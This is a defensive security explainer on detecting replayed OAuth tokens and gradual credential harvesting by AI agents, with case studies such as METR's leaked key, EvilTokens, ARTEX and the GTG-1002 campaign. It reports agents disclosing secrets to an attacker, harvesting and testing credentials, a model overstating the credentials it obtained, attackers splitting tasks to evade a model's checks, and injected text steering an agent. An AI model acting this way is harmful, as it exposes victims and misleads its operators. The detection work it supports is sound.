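Refresh tokens are more valuable to a thief than access tokens because they cover everything the user agreed to. The client also sends a refresh token back to the authorization server each time it uses one, so one server can watch for copies. The IETF's security guidance for OAuth, RFC 9700, requires that server to detect replayed refresh tokens from public clients, which are programs, such as an application on a laptop, that have no credential of their own to prove their identity. The server must either tie the refresh token to a key or use refresh-token rotation, in which each refresh token works once and the server then replaces it.

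Suppose Lindqvist also runs a copy of the release agent on his laptop as a public client. He signs in at 9:00, and the agent receives refresh token rt-60 and an access token that lasts an hour. A thief then copies rt-60 from the laptop.

| Time | Request | Authorization server's response |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | agent presents rt-60 | issues rt-61 and a new access token, and marks rt-60 as used |
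| 10:25 | thief presents rt-60 | finds that rt-60 is already used, refuses it and revokes rt-61 |
| 11:00 | agent presents rt-61 | refuses it, so Lindqvist must sign in again |

To do this, the server keeps a record that rt-60 and rt-61 belong to the same grant. It revokes rt-61 because it cannot determine whether the agent or the thief sent the second request. If the thief had gone first, at 9:40, the thief would have received rt-61, and the server would have detected the reuse when the agent made its ordinary refresh at 10:00. Revoking rt-61 is right in either case, although Lindqvist then has to sign in again.

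Revocation may not end the thief's access immediately. In the second case, the thief also received an access token at 9:40, and services that check tokens locally will accept it until 10:40. According to the developer blog hhow09, Okta's documentation describes a broader response that cancels every access token issued since the user signed in, but a service learns of the cancellation only if it asks the authorization server about the token. Short-lived access tokens limit how long a thief can use them, but Model Context Protocol only recommends them, while it requires rotation for public clients.

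Rotation cannot detect a thief who copies only an access token, as in the theft of at-101, because the thief never contacts the authorization server. It also depends on the legitimate client using its refresh token again. If Lindqvist closes the agent at 10:10 and the thief copies rt-61 from the disk at 10:30, nobody else will present rt-61, so the thief can exchange it for rt-62, then rt-63, without a clash. The IETF guidance recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, but the thief's requests keep the chain active.

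This gap matters more for agents than for applications that people use, because many agents run for a few minutes and never return. An agent should therefore ask the server to revoke its tokens when it finishes a task, so that any later attempt to use them fails and leaves a record.

### Two workers that look like a thief

Rotation assumes that only one program holds each refresh token, and an agent that splits its work can break this assumption. Here the laptop agent runs two workers that share one file of credentials, and nobody has stolen anything:

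| Time | Request | Authorization server's response |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.1 | worker A presents rt-60 | issues rt-61 and marks rt-60 as used |
| 10:00:00.3 | worker B presents rt-60 | finds that rt-60 is already used, refuses it and revokes rt-61 |
| 11:00:00.1 | worker A presents rt-61 | refuses it |

Worker B read the file before worker A had saved the new token. The server's records show the same sequence as in the theft, and both workers lose access. If this happens during an overnight job, the work may stop until Lindqvist signs in the next morning. A single worker can trigger the same alarm if the network fails after the server issues rt-61, because the worker never receives it and tries again with rt-60.

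A rough calculation shows how often workers might collide. Suppose each refreshes at a random moment in the last minute before the access token expires, and that a refresh takes half a second, including saving the new token. The chance that both start within half a second of each other is about

2 × 0.5 / 60 ≈ 1.7%.

With 24 refreshes a day, one pair of workers would trigger about 0.4 false alarms a day. Twenty-five pairs would trigger ten, which would use up the daily alert budget that Canale assumed. Workers that all refresh exactly at expiry would collide far more often.

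Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has shown users an error message that their refresh token was already used and that they must sign in again. Users cannot tell from the message whether another copy of the program or a thief used the token. The problem may grow as agents take on longer tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation cites long-running tasks as a reason for the new guidance on refresh tokens in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The proposal behind that guidance adds that authorization servers differ in when they issue refresh tokens and that some clients cannot store them safely.

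Authorization servers can reduce false alarms with a grace period, during which they accept a used refresh token again. Okta lets customers set a grace period of up to 60 seconds. With a period of 30 seconds, worker B would receive a token and both workers would continue. A thief who presented rt-60 within 30 seconds of worker A would also receive a token.

The server's response to the second request determines whether it can detect this thief later. If it sends rt-61 to both parties, they share a token again and may clash at the next refresh. But if it issues rt-61 to the agent and a separate rt-61b to the thief, each party has its own chain and they need never clash. The thief can then keep refreshing for as long as the server allows, well beyond the 30-second grace period. A company that uses a grace period should record every second use within it and check whether both requests came from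 the same machine. That check would clear the two workers, but also a thief running a program on Lindqvist's laptop.

Fixing the client avoids this trade-off. The workers can use a lock, so that worker B waits for worker A to refresh the token before reading the new one from the file. This is simple on one laptop but harder when the workers run on different machines, because one service then has to refresh tokens for all of them. Alternatively, each worker can have its own grant and its own chain of refresh tokens. The company then has more grants to manage, but a second use of a token becomes much stronger evidence of theft, and the company can identify the affected worker from the logs.

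### Tokens that need a private key

The encrypted connection itself can prove that the sender of a sender-constrained token holds the private key. Web connections use a protocol called TLS, in which the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client does so too. In *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, the authorization server associates a hash of the client's certificate with the token. Each service compares this hash with the certificate on the connection and must refuse the request with the error "invalid_token" if they don't match.

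A detector can treat that refusal as better evidence than a strange network address, since the sender had a genuine token but lacked the matching certificate and key. However, an agent that renews its certificate while still holding an old token will get the same error, because the hash covers the whole certificate. A company that gives its agents one-hour certificates could see these errors every hour unless each agent requests new tokens with each new certificate. To rule out this innocent cause, the service should log the certificate the sender presented, so that an analyst can check whether it belongs to the same agent. The error code alone is too general, because services also return it for expired tokens.

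The other method requires a new signed proof with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a scheme in which the client creates a key pair and the authorization server ties the access token to the public key. For each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short proof containing the request's web address and type, the time, a hash of the access token, and an identifier that the client never reuses. The service checks the signature and each of these details. If it remembers recent identifiers, it can also reject a proof it has already received.

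The outcome for a thief depends on what else the thief has taken besides at-101, and on how the receiving service is set up:

| What the thief has | Where the thief uses it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| token only | service that checks proofs | refused |
| token only | service that knows only bearer tokens | probably accepted |
| token and a proof from an earlier request | different service | refused, because the web address is wrong |
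| token and a recent proof | same service and same type of request | refused only if the service remembers used identifiers |
| token and proofs signed in advance | services named in the proofs | accepted until the token expires, unless the service requires a fresh value of its own |
| token and private key | any service that accepts the token | accepted |
| control of the running agent | any service that accepts the token | accepted |

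The second row is a risk while a company is upgrading to DPoP. A service that does not support DPoP generally ignores the key information in the token and treats it as an ordinary bearer token. A thief therefore needs only one such service that accepts at-101. Services that support both bearer and key-bound tokens must refuse a key-bound token that arrives without a proof.

If ten servers share the repository's web address but not a record of the identifiers they have seen, a thief can send a copied proof to a server that has not received it. Fett and colleagues therefore also limit each proof to a short life, preferably seconds or minutes. To block proofs that an attacker has signed in advance with future times, the server can require the client's next proofs to include a nonce, an unpredictable value that the server chooses and the attacker could not have known when signing.

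These checks also produce false alarms. A client with a wrong clock sends proofs that look too old or too new. A client that repeats a failed request without signing a new proof sends the same identifier twice, so Fett and colleagues recommend a new proof for every retry. A server demands a nonce by refusing a request with a particular error code, so these refusals are part of normal traffic. A detector should ignore these refusals, treat clock errors as weak evidence, and alert only on tokens that arrive with the wrong key.

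The last two rows of the table describe failures that no setting can fix. If the agent keeps its private key in the same folder as its tokens, a thief will probably copy both. The company can instead keep the key in a hardware module that never releases it. An attacker who controls the agent can then still have the module sign proofs, but ordinarily only while the agent is online. Hostile text in a document might also persuade the release agent to copy the web shop's source code to an outsider. The agent would be using its own token and key, so there would be no replay to detect.

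The IETF guidance recommends sender-constrained access tokens, with allowances for systems where they are impractical. But the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) prescribe the bearer format, and the standards they list as their basis include neither of the two methods for tying a token to its sender. A company whose agents follow MCP's rules gets protection against tokens meant for other services, and refresh token rotation for public clients. It has to rely on context to detect a copied access token sent to the right service.

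### Signals from the context of a request

A context detector compares each use of a token with the conditions under which the authorization server issued it and with earlier uses. The simplest comparison is of network addresses. For people, detectors often add an estimate of distance. The two uses of at-101 were 18 seconds apart, so if the addresses belonged to cities 900 km apart, the holder would have had to travel at

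900 km / 18 s = 50 km/s,

or 180,000 km/h. This "impossible travel" is good evidence that two people are using one person's account. It is weaker for agents, because one agent may run workers in several data centres or send requests through a gateway in another country.

For agents, it is more useful to check whether the network belongs to the company or one of its providers, and whether the address keeps changing back. When a company moves the release agent to another data centre, the log shows the old address for a while and then only the new one. When a thief uses a copied token while the agent is still working, requests from the two addresses alternate. A detector can count these switches, but it should first group addresses by provider, because gateways that share traffic among several addresses also cause many switches.

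Even this rule can raise a false alert if the log is badly organised. In the log of build 812, the approval service recorded Moreno's answer at 10:05:40 with the agent's token, at-101, and the address of her own device, 192.0.2.60. A rule that looks for one token at two addresses would raise an alert on this normal approval. The service should record the reviewer's address in a separate field.

Programs usually include their name and version in each request, so a token is worth investigating if it has always arrived from one program and suddenly arrives from a general-purpose Python library. However, upgrading the agent can also change these details, and a careful attacker can copy the expected name. New kinds of requests are harder to disguise, because the attacker usually wants something that the agent doesn't normally fetch. If the release agent has never copied a whole repository in 60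 days of records, its first attempt is suspicious even from a familiar address, although a new assignment from Lindqvist could explain it.

Microsoft combines several of these signals in Entra ID Protection, a service that looks for compromised accounts. According to its documentation, one detection for software accounts builds a baseline over 2 to 60 days. It can raise an alert when a later sign-in has an unfamiliar network address or provider, country, client program, target service or type of credential. Short-lived agent copies don't last long enough to build their own baseline, so it has to belong to the pooled identity. For people's accounts, an "anomalous token" alert covers unusual token lifetimes and unfamiliar locations. Microsoft warns that it has tuned this alert to be noisier than others at the same risk level, to catch replays that would otherwise go unnoticed.

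Amazon uses a narrower signal in GuardDuty, the monitoring service for its cloud platform, AWS. A virtual machine on AWS can receive temporary credentials for the programs that run on it. GuardDuty raises an alert when someone uses those credentials from an address outside AWS, and has a related alert for use from another AWS account. This needs little history, because the credentials were issued to a known machine. False alarms occur when a company routes its machines' traffic through its own offices before it reaches the internet, because legitimate requests then seem to come from outside AWS. The alerts also miss an attacker who sends requests from the original machine. An attacker who operates from the victim's own network, as in one campaign reported by Google, can defeat most address checks.

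Neither company's documentation gives a measured recall for these alerts. Judging by their design, the GuardDuty alert should be more precise because it tests one expectation that rarely changes. Defenders could test most agent tokens in a similar way if the authorization server recorded, when it issued each token, which machine or network the token was for. Broader signals, such as a new client program, are more useful as inputs to a risk score than as separate alerts.

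### Salesloft Drift

The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens in August 2025 is a large-scale test of both approaches. Google's threat-intelligence team found that the attackers exported data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August and searched it for further credentials, such as AWS keys and passwords. They deleted the export jobs, but the logs survived. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

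Rotation might have exposed the attackers if they had used refresh tokens that Drift was still using. But the IETF requires detection of replayed refresh tokens only for public clients, which doesn't include a service like Drift that runs on its owner's servers and can normally keep a secret. Tying the tokens to a key would have stopped a thief who had only the tokens. The attackers had reached Drift's cloud systems, though, so they might have been able to take or use the key too unless Salesloft had kept it in separate hardware.

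The requests' source addresses and client names were clearer signs. Google listed addresses belonging to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and to ordinary cloud hosts, along with client names that included common Python libraries. Requests from Drift's integration should have come from Drift's own servers, so a customer could have detected many of these requests with a fixed list of expected addresses and no baseline. Okta reported that attackers tried a stolen Drift token against its Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from approved addresses. Okta sells identity products and so has an interest in reporting this, but the comparison is persuasive because the same stolen access worked at hundreds of companies. Such a list is practical for an integration with a few stable addresses, but much less so for agents on employees' laptops.

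### EvilTokens

EvilTokens is a phishing kit that criminals have used against Microsoft 365 accounts since at least February 2026. It abuses a sign-in method for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions and printers. The device shows a short code, the user enters it on a Microsoft page on another device, and Microsoft gives the first device its tokens. TechNadu's *EvilTokens* explains that in the attack, the attacker starts the session that generates the code, so when the victim approves the sign-in, Microsoft sends the access and refresh tokens to the attacker. WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, notes that the victim completes a genuine Microsoft login, including the second factor, so attackers don't need a convincing copy of the login page.

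The server issued the tokens to the session that uses them, so this isn't strictly token replay, and the protocol checks raise no alarm. Only the attacker holds the refresh token, so rotation detects no reuse. If Microsoft tied the tokens to a key, it would be the attacker's key. The one-time identifiers would also pass the check, because the attacker would sign a new proof for each request.

The best opportunity for detection is when the user approves the code. A rule can alert when someone who has never used device codes approves one, or when the session that requested the code and the user who approved it are on unrelated networks. The second condition works well for televisions, which are usually on the same network as the user's phone, but poorly for agents. An engineer who signs an agent in on a remote server may enter the code on a laptop in another country, which produces the same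 network mismatch as the attack. Companies can reduce the problem by disabling device codes for employees who don't need them. That would probably cover many of the likely victims, since Help Net Security's *EvilTokens ramps up device code phishing targeting Microsoft 365 users* (2026) reports that the documented campaigns mainly targeted staff in finance, human resources, and transport and logistics.

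A company that misses the approval can still look for what the attacker does next. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, examined a control panel called ARToken that shares infrastructure with EvilTokens. The panel lets its users read email, copy files from SharePoint and keep access through a Primary Refresh Token, which Microsoft uses to sign a device in to many applications. If a finance employee's account approves a device code, then connects from a new provider to read mail and starts copying files, the company has several signals in sequence. By then, the attacker may already have the data. The company also has to revoke the tokens when it receives the alert, because changing the password may leave some of them working.

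### METR's stolen key

The theft at METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, involved a simpler credential. In March 2026 a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine reachable from the internet. A fault in the application had silently disabled its login check. An attacker found the machine, asked an agent for the key it used to reach a model provider, and got it. The attacker also installed a separate key for returning to the machine, then used the stolen model key for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the provider had given METR the credits for free.

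The agent could disclose the key because it had access to it, and the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues forbids such access. Anyone who had the key could use it. Because the key was static, it had no refresh step that could reveal a second holder, and users did not have to prove they held a matching private key. Misuse could be detected only from the context of the requests, such as the address they came from. METR does not say where the attacker's requests came from, so an address check might have worked, but the attacker also had access to the researcher's machine and could have sent them from there.

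The volume of use should have been a strong signal. Over three weeks, $600,000 is about $28,600 a day. METR, however, regularly runs evaluations that consume large amounts of model output. If its daily spending normally varied with a standard deviation of $30,000, an invented figure, the theft would have added only

28,600 / 30,000 ≈ 0.95

to the day's score, far below an alert threshold of 4. At an organisation whose spending varied by $3,000, the same theft would have added 9.5.

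METR gives further reasons for the delay. Its staff were used to unexplained errors from model providers, including messages about exceeding usage limits, many of which did not reflect heavy use. Its internal dashboard did not show these rejected requests to all users. The credits were free, so METR received no bill that might have raised questions, and keys of this type had no spending limit. METR eventually noticed that the increase in usage did not come from any evaluation. A detector could check for this every day by comparing each key's usage with a list of planned work, which would have been far more informative in this case than total usage.

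Since the theft, METR has added spending alerts to keys where possible, begun monitoring for unusual key use, shortened the life of its credentials and worked to remove alerts that staff had learned to ignore. Separate keys for separate projects would make spending alerts more effective, because METR could then set low limits on the keys that its large evaluations don't use. At the average rate of this theft, the attacker would have passed a limit of $5,000 a day in a little over four hours, but a large evaluation could reach that limit just as quickly.

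## Detecting the gradual accumulation of credentials

In progressive credential harvesting, an attacker collects several credentials instead of the single key that METR's attacker needed, often through an agent that has permission to read them all. Three copies of the release agent made the three unusual reads over eight working days, and none of the reads required Moreno's approval or a stolen token. To detect such reads, a detector has to keep a running record of the credentials the agent has collected and flag when there are too many or they grant too much access.

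### What to count

A detector can measure a collection in at least five ways. Suppose the three unusual reads all came during ordinary deployments of the web shop, and the agent's usual work over the same eight days used 12 other secrets. Suppose also that the backup storage holds copies of data from 30 production systems.

| Measure | What the detector counts | Result for the eight days |
|---|---|---|
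| distinct secrets | different secrets that the agent read, however often | 15 |
| first-time reads | secrets that no copy of the agent had read before | 3 |
| new permissions | rights that the agent gained | 0 |
| unrelated secrets | secrets that the agent read but its task did not need | 3 |
| combined reach | systems whose data or functions the newly read credentials open together | 32 |

The number of distinct secrets an agent reads is easy to calculate, but it is a weak sign of harvesting when the agent has broad duties. Counting only first-time reads excludes routine work, so an unusual collection stands out more. The detector should identify each secret by name, not version, because otherwise every routine key replacement would count as a new secret.

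To decide whether a secret is unrelated to a task, the detector needs a list of the secrets each kind of task uses, which it can build from earlier runs. If the agent didn't read the payment-gateway key in any of its last 200 web-shop deployments, run-117 probably didn't need it. This works for repetitive jobs, but nobody can list in advance the secrets needed for a request such as "find out why backups fail".

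New permissions matter because an attacker can gain access without reading any secret. ARTEX is an open-source framework, originally for security testing, in which language-model agents carry out break-ins. *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, an @IT article on Microsoft's findings, describes an intrusion involving ARTEX in which the attackers added their own credential to an application and gave the application the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Microsoft's cloud directory. A detector that counted only reads of secrets would have missed both steps.

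Combined reach can matter more than any of the counts. Let R(C) be the number of systems that a set of credentials C opens. If one agent reads five keys that each open a different test database, and another reads one administrator key that opens 60 production systems, the first has R = 5 and the second has R = 60. A detector that counts secrets would nevertheless rank the first agent as five times as suspicious.

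Some credentials are useful only in combination. If the company encrypts its backups, the storage key alone gives a thief unreadable files and the decryption key alone gives nothing at all, but together they open the data of 30 systems. The detector should therefore calculate how much each new credential c adds to what the agent already holds:

gain = R(C ∪ {c}) − R(C).

Here, whichever key the agent reads first adds nothing, and the other adds 30. A label such as "low sensitivity" on each key would hide the effect of having both.

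Counting the systems that credentials open also undervalues some credentials. A key for a language-model provider, such as the one stolen from METR, may open none of the company's own systems but still be valuable to a thief. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes thefts of cloud and AI access in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. A company can give each system or key a value and add these up, but someone has to choose the values and keep them up to date.

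### The cumulative-sum test

Once the company has chosen a measure, it needs a rule for raising an alarm. A daily threshold misses slow collection, as the release agent's score of z = 1 on its unusual days showed, and lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a maintenance agent normally reads one new secret a day. If the company alerts on more than two in a day, an attacker can still take one extra every day. Ordinary work would also set off that alert about one day in 12, assuming the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that occur at a steady average rate.

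The cumulative-sum test, which statisticians developed for quality control in factories, carries each day's excess over to the next. The detector keeps one number, S, for each agent and updates it daily:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k).

Here x(t) is the number of new secrets on day t, and k is an allowance a little above the normal level. On a day above the allowance S rises, and on a day below it S falls, though never below zero. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. With a normal level of 1, k = 1.5 and h = 4, the test gives these values:

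| New secrets read | S after day 1 | S after day 2 | S after day 4 | S after day 8 | S after day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one every day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| two every day | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.5, alarm |
| six on day 1 | 4.5, alarm | | | | |

An agent that reads one new secret a day never triggers an alarm. At two a day, S grows by 0.5 daily and first exceeds 4 on day 9, when the attacker has nine more secrets than normal work would have produced. At three a day, S grows by 1.5 daily and triggers the alarm on day 3. The six secrets in the last row could be legitimate, for example if Lindqvist has just given the agent a second product to maintain, but they still trigger an alarm at once.

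Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. With h = 6, the agent could read six new secrets in one day without an alarm, but an attacker who took one extra a day would go unnoticed until day 13. If the normal count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the original settings produce a false alarm about every 180 days for each agent. A company with 1,000 such agents would receive five or six a day, more than half of the ten-alert budget that Canale assumed. Raising h to 6 cuts the rate of false alarms by more than three quarters. Real work comes in clusters, so false alarms would be more frequent than this under either setting.

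An attacker who keeps the agent's average daily count at or below k can avoid the alarm indefinitely. If the attacker takes one extra secret every second day, the count alternates between two and one, and S alternates between 0.5 and 0. After 60 working days the attacker has 30 secrets. The company could lower k to 1.25, which would catch this pattern on day 15, but ordinary variation would then cause more false alarms.

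A baseline that keeps adapting also helps the attacker. If the company recalculates the normal level each month, the extra reads raise it from 1 to 1.5, and k may then rise to 2, which lets the attacker take one extra secret every day. The company can prevent this by keeping the old level until someone has checked why the agent's work has grown.

The release agent needs different settings because it seldom reads anything new. Its usual rate of 0.5 new secrets a fortnight is 0.05 per working day, so the company might choose k = 0.15 and h = 1.5. After the test-database password on the first Monday, S is 0.85. It falls slightly on the days between and reaches 1.40 after Thursday's payment-gateway key. On the second Wednesday, the backup-storage key raises it to 1.80, which triggers an alarm. This works only if all three copies count towards the same S. These settings would also trigger an alarm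 on any day when a legitimate deployment needed two new secrets.

The test needs only the agent's pooled name, the secret's name and the date. It doesn't account for the secrets' value, so the company should also run it on combined reach, with x as the gain in reach from each day's reads.

### Comparison with similar agents

A new secret is less suspicious if other agents with the same job also read it. Suppose the company has 40 release agents for different products. In the past 60 days, 38 of them have read the key that signs finished builds, and one has read the payment-gateway key. If p is the share of the group that has read a secret, a simple rarity score is

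−log₂ p.

The signing key (p = 38/40) scores 0.07, while the payment-gateway key (p = 1/40) scores 5.3. The detector can add up the scores of an agent's first-time reads over two weeks. Three secrets as rare as the payment-gateway key would total about 16, while first-time reads of three common keys would total close to zero.

Comparing an agent with similar agents is particularly useful after a change that affects all of them. If the company replaces its payment provider, all the release agents that handle payments start reading a new key in the same week. That is unusual compared with each agent's own baseline, but the group comparison shows that all of them have changed.

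The company needs an accurate record of which agents do the same job, and each group must have enough agents to compare. In a group of three, even a secret that only one agent reads scores 1.6. General assistants have no natural group, because two assistants may run the same software while one works for an accountant and the other for a network engineer.

The comparison also fails when an attacker controls the whole group. If all 40 release agents load the same instructions file and someone inserts an order to read the payment-gateway key, access to that key soon looks common. The detector should calculate p from an earlier period instead. It will raise an alarm for both the attack and the change of payment provider, and an analyst has to check the change records to tell them apart.

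### Following what a credential opens

To calculate combined reach, a detector needs a graph that links each credential to the systems it opens, and each system to the credentials stored there. The detector starts with the credentials an agent holds, adds the systems they open, then the credentials in those systems, and repeats until it finds nothing new.

Suppose the test-database password opens a server with an old configuration file, and that file contains a key for the build server, which can put software into production. The password opens only one system directly, but after two more steps its holder can change the web shop. A system that classifies passwords by name will rate this one as harmless because its name contains "test".

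Some links in the graph involve no stored secret. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who used language models to automate credential harvesting and went from a developer's own environment to full control of a cloud account in less than 72 hours. They abused the cloud platform's trust in identities from the service that built and deployed the company's software, so a graph that contained only passwords and keys would have missed their route.

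A single forgotten credential can also lead an attacker to many others. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, a secondary account that gives few details, describes an intrusion that began with one unused cloud key and spread through other systems and tokens to about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. The same source explains that ARTEX keeps its own graph of a target's domains, servers and services, which its planning agent uses to choose the next step. An attacker may therefore have a more current map of these systems than the defender has.

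The best evidence for detection with graphs comes from people's logins. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) tests a detector of lateral movement, an intruder's progress from machine to machine inside a network. The detector joins logins into paths and looks for those on which someone switches to different credentials and reaches a machine that the person at the start of the path could not have accessed. The test used 15 months of one company's records, with more than 780 million logins, and over 300 attack scenarios, almost all simulated. Hopper found 94.5% of the attacks and produced fewer than nine alerts a day on average. Earlier systems would have produced nearly eight times as many false positives to find the same number of attacks.

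That is a strong result within a realistic alert budget, but it may not carry over to agents. Hopper detects movement, so it could raise an alert when someone used the payment-gateway key to log in somewhere new. It would probably miss the collection itself, because the release agent read all three secrets with its own permissions and from its usual place. A gateway that handles requests for hundreds of agents would also make it harder to work out who started each path.

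A reachability graph also requires a current list of permissions, trust relationships and places where credentials are stored. Such lists often omit hard-coded keys, which Token Security found behind about half of the external actions of its customers' chatbots. If the graph lacks a link, the detector underestimates what a credential gives access to. In companies with loose permissions, nearly every credential leads to nearly every system within a few steps, so each new secret adds almost nothing to R. These companies have to restrict access before the measure becomes useful.

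### Decoy credentials

Decoy credentials, also called honeytokens, require less knowledge of normal behaviour. The company creates a credential that opens nothing valuable and that no legitimate task needs, gives it an attractive name such as "payments-admin-backup", and puts it where a thief is likely to look. The company can raise an alert when someone reads the decoy, when someone tries to use it, or both.

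Decoy credentials that report only attempts to use them can miss an AI agent that collects credentials without using them. The security company GitGuardian gave an ARTEX agent a simulated code repository with nine planted credentials, some in old versions of files. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports that the agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated the repository. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when told only to do a general security assessment. But the model refused to use the credentials it found, so such decoys would have produced no alert.

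It isn't always possible to send an alert when an agent reads a decoy credential. An agent can download a whole repository and search it locally, in which case the repository's server records only the download. But a secret store can log each time a secret is read. The company should therefore put some decoys in the secret store and set alerts for when they are read. For decoys in code, it should set alerts for any attempt to use them.

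The chance of success depends on how greedy the attacker is. Suppose that 5 of the 100 secrets an agent can read are decoys, and that the attacker chooses at random. An attacker who takes three secrets reads at least one decoy with probability

1 − (95 × 94 × 93) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 14%.

For an attacker who takes 40, the chance is about 93%. However, a patient attacker does not choose at random. Attractive names raise the chance of detection, but an attacker who has seen the company's deployment scripts knows which secrets real tasks use and can avoid the others.

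Decoys also cause some false alarms, because programs read credentials they don't need. A backup copies every secret, a security scanner opens every configuration file, and a coding agent with an unclear task may search a whole folder. The company can exclude known backup and scanning accounts, but then an attacker who takes over one of them can read the decoys without raising an alarm. An attempt to sign in with a decoy is better evidence than a read, although a confused agent could make one while trying to finish a legitimate job.

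The published evidence on decoys is encouraging but limited. According to @IT, Microsoft observed less attack traffic and highly precise detection after deploying decoys, honeytokens and related measures against ARTEX, but the article gives no figures. Amazon's decoy sensors, which imitated the interfaces of popular language models, received requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that records of these requests exposed an operation that used stolen AI keys to pay for its search for more keys. Neither result measures recall, because nobody knows how many attackers avoided the decoys.

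### A harvesting campaign in under six hours

Defenders may have little time to detect credential harvesting, as a campaign described by Google Threat Intelligence Group in 2026 shows. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated the case in the second quarter of that year. An attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and set up a group of AI agents there. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacker used a coding chatbot, one prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a harvesting operation in less than six hours, compromising thousands of third-party credentials. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* adds that the instructions were ordinary text files that served as playbooks.

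The agents managed vulnerability scanning, fixed technical faults as they occurred and changed network addresses without human help. They worked from the victim's cloud, so their requests came from legitimate addresses and a list of known hostile addresses would probably not have stopped them. A limit on requests per address would have been weak because the agents changed addresses.

The organisation that owned the cloud infrastructure was best placed to see the campaign. Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would mean more than five a minute. The organisation's records could have shown new programs, frequent address changes and connections to many unfamiliar outside systems. The number of different destinations contacted per hour would have been a good signal, since most business software contacts a fairly stable set of services.

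A company that lost only two credentials could have a cumulative sum far below the limit, however fast the whole campaign was. It could still group incoming requests by cloud customer or provider instead of by single address, and look for the same kind of probe from each group. The cloud provider can do this more reliably because it knows which customer is using each address.

Attackers also leave traces when they test which stolen credentials work. Google found a separate server that hosted a credential-management framework called Recon and a dashboard that organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) describes another operation that collected secrets, tested them and used AI to help sort them. A test may consist of one successful login followed by no real work. The company that issued the credential can look for cases where someone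 logs in from a new network and only checks what the credential is allowed to do. This is a weak signal for an agent that often checks its permissions, but a much stronger one for a key that has been idle for months.

### GTG-1002

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign that included long periods of collection inside the victims' networks. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

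The operators claimed to work for security companies and divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate to the model on its own. After a human gave permission, the agents collected credentials from internal services and configurations, tested them and recorded which systems each one gave access to, in effect building the reachability graph described above.

Anthropic could see only the use of Claude. The traces in this table are therefore what the reported actions would normally leave in a victim's logs:

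| Reported action | Likely trace | Useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| take certificates from configurations | one identity reads many certificates for the first time | first-time reads |
| test credentials on internal interfaces, databases, container registries and logging systems | the same credential appears at many services, often with refusals | services tried per credential |
| extract account details and password hashes from a database | an account that normally makes small queries reads a whole table | combined reach |
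| create an account for later access | a new account appears soon after the large query | new permissions |

The credential tests should have been the clearest sign. Suppose an agent tries each of 20 credentials at 30 services, and each credential works at two of them. Of its 600 attempts, 40 succeed and 560 fail. At three attempts a second, this takes a little over three minutes. Each service logs only 20 attempts, which may go unnoticed, so the company has to combine all 30 logs to see the full pattern.

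The model's own errors may have added to the failures. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and the operators had to check its results. Trying such a credential produces a refused login, which a detector can count. This advantage for defenders is temporary, because more accurate models will make fewer useless attempts.

GTG-1002 peaked at several operations per second, but it also kept its context across sessions over several days. A cumulative sum attached to the identity would carry earlier reads over from one session to the next. Little research has tested how well detectors handle attacks that build up across sessions. Chu treats these attacks as a separate class and found that none of the benchmarks in the survey tested them.

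People reviewed the harvested credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems, so there was sometimes a delay between collection and use. An alert on the first unusual reads, rather than only on use, could have given the victim a chance to replace those credentials before the attackers used them.

### When the collection takes minutes

A detector that updates once a day is too slow to stop a five-minute theft. In a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found an application's secret and signed in as that application. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets. The victim had less than five minutes to react, because the search took place on GitHub and left nothing in the victim's logs. Help Net Security says the agent used ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's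 *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed this case only to agentic software in general.

A batch of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the Key Vault interface, and about 28 seconds later the agent succeeded with the correct version. This was unusual because an established application normally uses the same version every time. A sudden series of version errors from such an application, followed by successful reads of its secrets, would therefore be worth an immediate alert.

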